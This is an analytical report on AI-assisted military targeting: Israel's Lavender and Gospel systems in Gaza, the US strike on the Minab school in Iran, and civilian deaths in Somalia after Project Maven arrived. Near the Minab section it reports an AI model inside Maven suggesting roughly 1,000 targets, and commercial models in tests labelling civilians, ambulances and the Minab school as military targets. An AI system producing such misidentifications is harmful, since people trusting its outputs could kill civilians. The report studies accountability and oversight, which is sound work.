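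Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers say that approval became a formality at this pace. The military answers that its analysts must examine every target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the evidence pointed more to speed than to accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

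### What the three systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that staff had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day" during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates that this pace, if it lasted a year, would be an increase of 72,900%. However, the comparison is between quiet years and 11 days of war, and by 2021 a new targeting division with hundreds of staff was using AI, so the software alone does not explain the increase. One member of that division told +972 Magazine that they had "no time to delve deep into the target".

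As Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024), also for +972, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it looks for the same features in other residents. Officers set the threshold for treating someone as a potential target.

In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. Some people in the training data are labelled as militants and everyone else is left unlabelled, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

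The exact features are secret, but the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar system in a book. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. People who have lost their homes in a war also change phones and move.

Where's Daddy tracks people already on a target list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered his family home. Officers told Abraham that they usually attacked suspects there, at night, because home was the easiest place to find them.

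### What the officers described

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. +972 published their accounts on 3 April 2024 and shared them with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them.

In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Someone had to cross-check the evidence of each man's role, find his address and confirm that he was there. Several people discussed the target and a legal adviser signed off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After 7 October, the military extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. The number of possible targets rose from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

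About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

B., a senior officer, said his only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and that hearing the person's voice was enough to confirm it. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said. Permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm. This is B.'s estimate of the time he spent on each identity check, and nobody has published a measurement for the whole army.

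Two officers said the military set a limit on how many civilians it was acceptable to kill for each junior suspect. One put the limit at 15 and the other at 20. B. said it fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and later rose again. The officers said the military accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

Software estimated how many people were in each house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted five people in a house that once had ten residents. Staff did not watch each house to count the people inside.

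Nobody outside +972 and the Guardian can check who these officers are, and their accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after a week or two. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. But some officers admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them. One had added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The officers were also not all hostile to Lavender, and B. trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

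### What the Israeli military replied

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist" in a statement published on its website the same day (The Washington Times, 2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. The IDF said that appearing in the database does not make someone a confirmed operative whom forces may attack.

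IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions. Under those definitions, a lawful target is a member of an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or anyone taking a direct part in the fighting. Commanders must also weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target, using the information available before the strike. The IDF said it makes no blanket assessments and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive.

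The Israeli military also defended its choice of weapons. It said that most of its munitions are guided and that aircraft computers calculate a precise release point for the rest. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields, said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and rejected any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In June 2024, it said that an analyst must independently investigate each suggestion from Gospel, that an authorised officer must approve it, and that the data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

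Parts of the IDF's reply are compatible with the officers' testimony about what they did, because the reply describes what IDF directives require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The military's denial that it uses software to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, in footage obtained by +972 and its partner Local Call. He stressed that people make the final decisions. The military seems to have used software to score people, and the real dispute is over how carefully analysts checked the people it scored highly.

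### How long 37,000 checks would take

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. If the military wanted to finish in two weeks, a reviewer working eight hours a day with no days off would have 112 hours.

| Time per name | Total review time | Reviewers needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 28 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 331 |
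| 8 hours | 296,000 hours | 2,643 |

A second independent check of every name would double these figures. However, officers needed to review only the people they intended to strike, which would have taken less time.

The targeting division had hundreds of staff before the war. Spending five minutes on each name would have occupied a small share of them, and spending an hour would have been demanding but possible. The old procedure may have taken much longer than an hour per suspect, and Israel may not have had 2,600 spare analysts who could do it.

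B. said he did dozens of checks a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks take 20 minutes. At five minutes each they would take five hours, which would still fit into a shift. He probably had other duties, but the number of names alone does not explain why each check was so short.

B. gave a different reason, that Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. This resembles the automation bias in the aircraft experiments, but the officers described a standing protocol, as with the Patriot crews, rather than individual lapses. Another officer said he would not invest manpower and time in verifying a junior militant.

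The volume was also partly a choice. Commanders shouted for more targets, B. said, and on days when too few people scored above the threshold, officers attacked people with lower scores.

Amy Neustein defends the speed in an opinion piece for Israel National News, which Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* (2026) summarises. Hamas held more than 240 hostages, foreign governments were pressing Israel to finish quickly, and other enemies threatened it. She thinks relying only on human checks might have pushed the military towards cruder methods. Her argument has force when the target is a commander who is guarding hostages or about to launch rockets, but it is weaker when the target is a junior suspect asleep at home, whom one officer considered almost irrelevant to the fighting.

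### Which errors review could have corrected

Better human review would have had different effects on Lavender's errors, the permitted civilian toll and the time allowed for checks. Critics and defenders of the software often treat these as a single issue.

In the army's sample, 90% of the people Lavender flagged were correctly identified. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The error rate would also rise whenever officers lowered the threshold. +972 cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found them all, a list of 37,000 would be only 81% correct, unless the estimate was low or the others belonged to Islamic Jihad.

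Reviewers could have corrected many of these errors. According to B., most of them happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice would reveal that the phone had passed to the man's wife, but not to his brother. An analyst with time to compare older recordings or check where the phone was overnight would be more likely to notice the change. Lavender also confused people who shared a name and nickname, whom reviewers might have told apart by identity number or address.

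Some errors came from the definition of a militant. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A careful reviewer could reject such people as targets only if the rules said they were not militants. If the staff who checked the sample also used a loose definition, the true error rate was higher than 10%.

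Better identification would have done little to reduce the civilian deaths that officers were permitted to accept. Suppose officers approve strikes on 100 homes, each containing a targeted man and ten civilians, and ten of the targeted men are civilians identified by mistake. If every strike kills everyone inside, 1,010 civilians die, including the ten misidentified men. Perfect identification would cancel ten strikes and save 110 people, but the other 900 civilians would still die.

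If each of the 100 strikes would hit a house with ten civilians inside, a limit of five would stop them all, provided the count was accurate. B. recalled that when the limit fell to five, officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. But software set to assume that half the residents had left would count five civilians instead of ten, which would allow every strike. A reviewer could correct that estimate by watching the house. If the limit were 20, even an accurate count would allow the strike.

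The time allowed for review determined how many errors a reviewer could find, and only commanders could extend it. More time would not always help, because the information could go out of date after the review. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By 3 a.m., when the bomb fell, he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Even if the first check was perfect, someone needed to check again just before the strike, and the officers said that this did not always happen.

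### What later reporting adds

*Kill lists*, in the London Review of Books, reports that sources beyond Abraham's six officers have confirmed the use of all three systems across Gaza over two years.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it followed the law. The reported order supports the officers' account of a general allowance and is difficult to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it made no blanket assessments.

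In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The IDF disputed the figures. They do not measure how accurate Lavender was, because they cover ground fighting as well as air strikes and the database leaves out fighters Israel had not named.

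*Naza*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, presents soldiers' accounts of the targeting methods. The additional testimony is useful, but it comes through the same journalist. In a June 2026 paper, Woodcock and Rehak argued that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. Rehak credits journalists for much of what is known about the underlying data, so the paper's legal analysis cannot confirm how long officers spent on checks.

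Later coverage has broadened the 20-second claim. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, presents 20 seconds as the army's average. It also cites a later +972 report that Israel had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and had put no senior officer on trial. TRT Haber is strongly hostile to Israel, and a low number of cases does not by itself show which strikes were wrong.

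### The records that would settle it

The military's approval logs would be the most useful evidence. They may show when an officer opened each name, which intelligence he read and whether he rejected the name. If analysts examined targets as the IDF describes, the logs should show that they opened the underlying intelligence and rejected roughly one name in ten, the error rate the army found in its own sample. If they rejected almost no names and kept most files open for only a few seconds, that would support B. Investigators would also have to look for evidence that other staff had checked the names earlier.

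Separating the three causes would require Lavender's threshold for each day, the notes from the original sample, the orders that set the civilian limits, and the estimate for each house. These records would show, for example, whether a family died because an analyst missed a mistake or because the rules permitted the strike even with a correct count.

Military files may not show who died. The officers said that staff stopped checking the results of strikes on junior suspects, and +972 reported, according to TRT Haber, that the military recorded as terrorists all those killed after an algorithm had marked them. Investigators would therefore need to visit a random sample of strike sites, as in northern Iraq, and could compare what relatives and neighbours told them with hospital records and the armed groups' own death notices. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to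 within three percentage points.

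## The Minab school strike and where the fault lay

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children. US military records still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which it had once been.

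Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. Kayhan, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, later reported 168 dead in total, about 120 of them pupils. Amnesty International's count is close to Kayhan's, at 156 dead, including 120 children. The state media figure of 168 children may therefore come from mistaking the total for the number of children.

### What is known and from whom

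The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had found the United States responsible. Sources told Reuters (2026) the same day that the people who built the target folders appeared to have used outdated intelligence. WYSU (2026) reported that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, with interviews of everyone from the planners to those who fired.

A general from outside US Central Command, which carried out the strike, submitted findings in April, and the command has held them since. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had not ordered the usual last stage of damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation replaced this review and needed more time because the failures went back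 years. One of CNN's sources said the investigation and the review could have run at the same time, and thought leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a similar review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump.

In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It appears not to have been released by early December. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), which discussed the legal questions on 17 November, still relied on publicly available information. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay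 that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished, although officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months.

The findings therefore come mainly from unnamed officials who took part in the investigation and spoke to Bloomberg, and from CNN's unnamed sources. The two groups may overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. These sources may also want to influence who is blamed. The satellite images are firmer evidence because anyone can buy them.

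KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he would accept the investigation's result. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence might have been to blame, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### How a school stayed on record as a naval base

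Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg used commercial images to date the end of the building work to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and an image from December 2025 seems to show people playing in the yard, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

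There was a base next to the school, less than 100 yards away according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The images of the wall and the separate entrance contradict his claim, unless he meant only that the school and the base were neighbours.

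Sources disagree about whether analysts noticed the change. Newser's *Human error not AI blamed in Iran school strike*, a summary of reporting by Semafor, says that analysts failed to spot subtle differences in the images and either overlooked the school or never entered it in US databases. Officials cited by Bloomberg say that some analysts did notice, and that one recorded the changes in 2019, but in the system that had no connection to the main targeting database. If Semafor's sources are right, analysts need more time or better training. Bloomberg's account suggests a different problem, that nobody who built the target list could see what an analyst had recorded seven years earlier.

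### The last days before the war

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalise those targets.

Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list and working out how each target served the operation's aims. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. It mainly sped up judging whether striking a naval base would help the campaign, which is separate from checking whether the building was still part of a base. Even so, people who spend hours with a file may notice things they were not looking for.

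Analysts could not update every record in time, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats and left many fixed sites for later, according to a CNN report of 7 July cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense if the only worry is that a target may have moved, but a building's use can also change. Bloomberg reports that the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's target list. If both accounts are right, the Minab site was a low priority for checking even though it was a high-priority target.

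The Pentagon keeps its target records in an older database called MIDB and in MARS, the newer AI-supported platform that will replace it. CNN's sources say both systems marked records on Iran as needing an update before use, but senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school.

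A commander could have thought, correctly, that each old record was probably still right. But suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of the first day's targets had records this old and 1% of such records were now wrong. Each record would have a 99% chance of being correct, but the list would contain about three mistakes, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. With enough old records, a commander who approves them all can expect to hit something that is no longer a military target.

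Most of the targets could have waited. Washington chose the date of the attack, and the building in Minab was a fixed site that could have been struck a week later. The argument for haste was surprise, since Iran would have moved launchers and aircraft once the bombing began, but this was not a reason to put a fixed site with a ten-year-old record on the first day's list.

### What each check could have caught

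A review by Central Command's civilian-harm team was the check most likely to have found the school. The Biden administration had built up such teams after the 2021 Kabul strike. Their members map civilian life around a proposed target, estimate how many civilians are there and suggest lower-risk ways to strike. A team reviewing the Minab site would have had the school's website, the painted walls and the play markings as evidence.

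Nobody on the civilian harm team reviewed the Minab strike. About 200 people once worked on civilian harm across the Pentagon, according to ProPublica figures cited by Straight Arrow News. Hegseth cut several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few of the posts. Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) reports that a resolution to impeach him cites these cuts and the deaths at Minab, and that it fell eight votes short of reaching the House floor in November.

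The cuts were only part of the reason. Officials told Bloomberg that leaders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Its reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and if nobody consulted the team, ten people would have caught no more mistakes than one person. Even if planners had consulted the team, it would have needed time. At half an hour per site, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about six working days for a team of ten and more than 12 weeks for one person. With a few days' notice, a full team could have covered much of the list, starting with the oldest records. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether a review would have led to a warning.

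Less is public about the other checks:

- Published accounts do not say whether the school was on the no-strike list. Madhani, Frankel and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification*, a correction to an Associated Press story, confirm that a Pentagon office was discussing how to update out-of-date lists.
- Intelligence agencies could have given a second opinion if Central Command had asked for this optional vetting. Nobody has said whether it did.
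- An estimate of civilian harm covers people around the target. Once the record called the school a naval building, the estimate would have treated the people inside as the enemy.
- A military lawyer could have asked how old the evidence was. The impeachment resolution also accuses Hegseth of firing some of the most senior military lawyers, but no public account connects those dismissals to the review of this target.
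- The crew who launched the missiles could confirm that they had entered the right coordinates. They fired from a ship and could not see the building.

The lawyer, the launch crew and the staff who estimated the harm would all normally start from the label in the target folder, so several of them could have done their jobs properly and still let a strike on a school go ahead.

### Would it have happened anyway?

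People who know the case have offered four explanations for the strike. One way to compare them is to ask, for each, whether the missiles would still have hit the school without the proposed cause.

Semafor's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error and old data. With a correct record, planners would have had no reason to aim at the school. They would still have attacked the base, and a stray missile might have hit the school, but the mistake that investigators describe could not have occurred. "Human error" is too broad a term, however, because it could cover both an analyst who overlooks a new wall and a commander who reads that a record is out of date but approves the strike anyway. Such a commander would be knowingly risking other people's lives, which better training in reading images would not prevent.

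Officials in the investigation also blame overreliance on AI. In March, officials had said an AI system was unlikely to be the source of the error, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Both accounts could be right, since people can rely too much on software that didn't make the mistake.

Some Central Command staff might have checked the date themselves if they had not believed that Maven would flag stale information. But CNN's sources say that the databases carried warnings and that senior commanders bypassed them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the databases but never appeared on Maven users' screens. Staff could then have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was current, an error of omission like those in the research on automation bias. If everyone saw the warnings, overreliance on Maven explains much less. No published account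 describes what the Maven screen showed for Minab, and that detail would help most in settling how much the AI was at fault.

Maven may also have mattered by making such a long target list possible. Without it, the staff available in 2026 would probably have prepared fewer targets. The Minab site might then have been left out, or it might have stayed because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority. Armed forces could prepare long lists before AI if they used enough people, as the targeting cell of about 2,000 did in 2003.

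It is also unclear whether the software chose the school. Bloomberg reports that staff entered the site into Maven along with others, and that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. Neither article shows whether a language model, a ranking formula or an officer put this site on the list.

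Palantir, which disclaims responsibility for the underlying data, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. On the published evidence, this is true in a narrow sense, because a flawless program would have made the same recommendation from the same record. A program that blocked records older than, say, two years would have stopped the strike, but nobody has shown that the Pentagon ordered such a feature.

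Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users of such tools often expect things the contract does not promise. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them have high-level clearances and keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. The company was therefore well placed to learn what users believed about Maven, though it may not have done so. Such a misunderstanding is partly the supplier's problem, even when the code works properly.

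The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The facts support this explanation as well as they support blaming the old record, because anyone who had compared a recent image with the label would have had strong reason to stop.

Hindustan Times reports that the mission, in a non-binding 18-page report, also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike that scattered tungsten pellets killed 22 people. Kayhan quotes the mission as finding that the United States was aware of a significant risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Kayhan has an obvious interest in choosing the harshest passages, but this one is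 consistent with the quotation in Bloomberg's report. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) notes that the mission found that Iran may also have committed crimes.

CNN's account of the bypassed warnings is the best public evidence of recklessness. It would be stronger if it showed who approved the Minab target and what that officer had read. A commander who sees a warning attached to many old records can infer that some are probably wrong, but can't tell from the warning which of the listed sites is a school.

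A White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The White House did not address the evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) had argued in March that the strike was more than a "blameless mistake", because the military had plainly not taken all feasible precautions.

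The best-supported causes are the old record and the decision to strike without updating it. Without either one, the school would very probably still be standing. The haste, the missing review and the trust in Maven each made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake, but the published evidence does not show that removing any one of them alone would have prevented the strike on the school.

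### The checks Palantir added

The tools that Palantir added to Maven after the strike check for inconsistencies in the intelligence and for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. The person gave no figures, so outsiders don't know how many targets the tools screened, how many flags were false alarms or whether commanders dropped any targets as a result.

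Whether the tools would have saved the school depends on how they work. If they check only the age of a record, they repeat a warning MIDB and MARS already gave. If they search for contradictory notes, they would have needed access to the separate system that held the analyst's 2019 remarks. A tool that compared recent imagery with the label might have detected the play markings without any note. Bloomberg's source does not say which of these the tools do.

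What happens after a target is flagged matters as much as the flag itself. Commanders in a hurry had already bypassed one set of warnings and could bypass another. An alert shared by hundreds of targets also gives staff little help in deciding which to examine first. A stronger design would take a flagged target off the list until a named officer had looked at recent imagery and recorded what it showed. That would have slowed the opening attack, which is presumably why some commanders would resist it, but it would also leave a record of who had decided to go ahead.

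### Nobody near the target

No published account mentions an observer, an informant or live video that confirmed the target before the strike. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said there were limits on what they could share, and they would leave out any secret source in Minab. The published accounts therefore do not establish that the strike happened because no ground controller was there.

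Someone in Florida with a recent satellite image, or possibly just an internet connection, would have known at once that the building at Minab was a school, as would a person in the street. The people who approved the strike did not look or did not receive what others had seen. In west Mosul, by contrast, the families were hidden in a house where neither the observers nor the drones could see them.

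Someone nearby might have made more difference once the attack had begun. Bloomberg counts two missiles, Just Security describes three impacts, and Yeniçağ reports that the school was hit twice, 40 minutes apart. If there was such a gap, a person in Minab with a line to Central Command could have reported that children were there before the second missile hit. Even then, the children might not have been saved. Hospital staff in Kunduz had such a line, and the gunship kept firing for 19 minutes after their first call.

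## Civilian harm since AI entered US targeting

A single strike like the one on Minab can't show whether AI has made American attacks more or less dangerous to civilians overall. Maven's supporters say the software helps staff notice people they would otherwise kill. But reported civilian deaths in Somalia tripled after Maven arrived, according to a November 2026 analysis by The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. The rules for attacking people in Somalia had also changed nine months before the software arrived.

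### How AI could spare civilians

People who watch drone video for hours get tired and miss things, whereas software processes every frame the same way. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Manson's book on Maven, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team tried Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. A missile can reach its target in less time than that difference, so the software could have saved his life. But this was a test on one video, and the review does not report how many rocks or bushes Maven would have mistaken for people.

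Software can also combine information stored in different places. In Afghanistan, a Palantir data platform showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). A similar search might show staff that a suspect's house belongs to an aid worker.

After the 2021 Kabul strike, which did not involve Maven, a member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on Google's resistance to the project. He wrote that the ten victims would have lived if the Pentagon had started using AI to analyze its drone video sooner. The military's own video showed a child, and an alert might have made someone look, but software that detects people and vehicles would not have identified the package as a laptop.

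A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives never say how. Kraus thinks her complaint is easy to answer because AI can spot civilians whom people miss. He still considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes.

Recognising a civilian is also harder than detecting a person. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, tested commercial models from eight companies on hypothetical military cases. The models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Many also labelled the school in Minab a military objective from satellite images as recent as 2025. Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school most often,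 replied that the tests measured image recognition rather than performance in a real operation. That is fair, and Maven's own detection models may do better. NDTV gives no score for human analysts on the same images. But the results give reason to doubt that a newer model would have recognised the school without help.

### Maven's first deployments

The Pentagon wanted Maven in the field by the end of 2017. That December, the Maven team took the first algorithms to Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed. A team member knew a commander in Somalia, and Manson told Hendrix that a failure there would not "ruffle so many feathers". Maven also reached Iraq and Syria that month.

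The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off as it recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also flagged far too much, and sometimes labelled clouds as flying school buses. The operators soon disconnected it. The project then sent someone who understood drone video to work with them and adjust the display. They had to choose, for example, between drawing a box around a person and covering him with a blob that might hide a weapon on his shoulder. During a live raid, the software finally spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, Kraus reports, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

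Project Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which quotes The Intercept's article. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Some later models also did worse in new terrain, falling from 70% success in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre, or about 1,000 in a 10-by-10-kilometre area. People have to reject these, so the number of false detections does not show how many wrong strikes followed.

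### What Airwars counted in Somalia

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi used Airwars data to compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
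|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians reported killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

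The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. About 9 of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five) harmed civilians. With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the risk had stayed the same.

Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and US forces probably or certainly acted nearby, and "weak" if it has a single source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that were rated fair or that US forces had confirmed. Shabibi counts at least 104 deaths over two periods that cover only four years. Unless Airwars has since upgraded some claims, his totals must include weaker ones. The 79 deaths are the lowest number that sources reported, and some of those reports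 may be wrong. Part of the rise between the two periods could also reflect better local reporting.

The official count is a worse basis for comparison. By early 2020, AFRICOM had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia, the mother and daughter at El Buur. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, researchers who reviewed 37 of AFRICOM's assessments of reported harm in Somalia and Libya found that it had not interviewed any civilian witnesses.

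### The rules changed before Maven arrived

Until March 2017, US forces in Somalia needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. President Trump removed that requirement by designating parts of the country an area of active hostilities. Donald Bolduc, the general who then commanded US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that AFRICOM carried out strikes it would previously have ruled out. He said the military treated any man of fighting age as a legitimate target if it saw him with suspected al-Shabab members in an area it considered supportive of the group. Such a rule could increase civilian deaths and hide them, because the military would count the dead as militants.

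US air strikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Looser rules could explain the increase even if AI played no part, and Shabibi acknowledges that they contributed, along with the growing use of private contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation that also used Airwars data and linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes.

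Shabibi's earlier period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new, looser ones. A fairer test would compare those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, since the looser rules applied to both. Researchers could do this now because Airwars dates its incidents, although nine months may contain too few strikes for a firm answer. They would also need the exact day Maven arrived, because a strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 could belong to either period. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes this strike, which allegedly killed civilians.

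It's also uncertain who carried out some of the earlier strikes. A United Nations analysis counted 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and described only 14 as "US supported", according to Horn Diplomat. Airwars attributed 64 to US forces over roughly the same time. The two may have used different definitions, but the earlier period had only 25 deaths, so attributing even one deadly strike to the wrong country would noticeably change the comparison.

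The most serious problem is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. The operators at Baledogle had disconnected the software for a time, so some of the 153 later strikes probably involved no AI. The published account of the mistake at El Buur, which falls in the later period, attributes it to people watching video.

Strike numbers since then have changed more with the president than with the technology. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell under Biden while Maven was spreading through the US military, so Maven did not force the number up. It may still have made the strikes that a president allowed easier to carry out.

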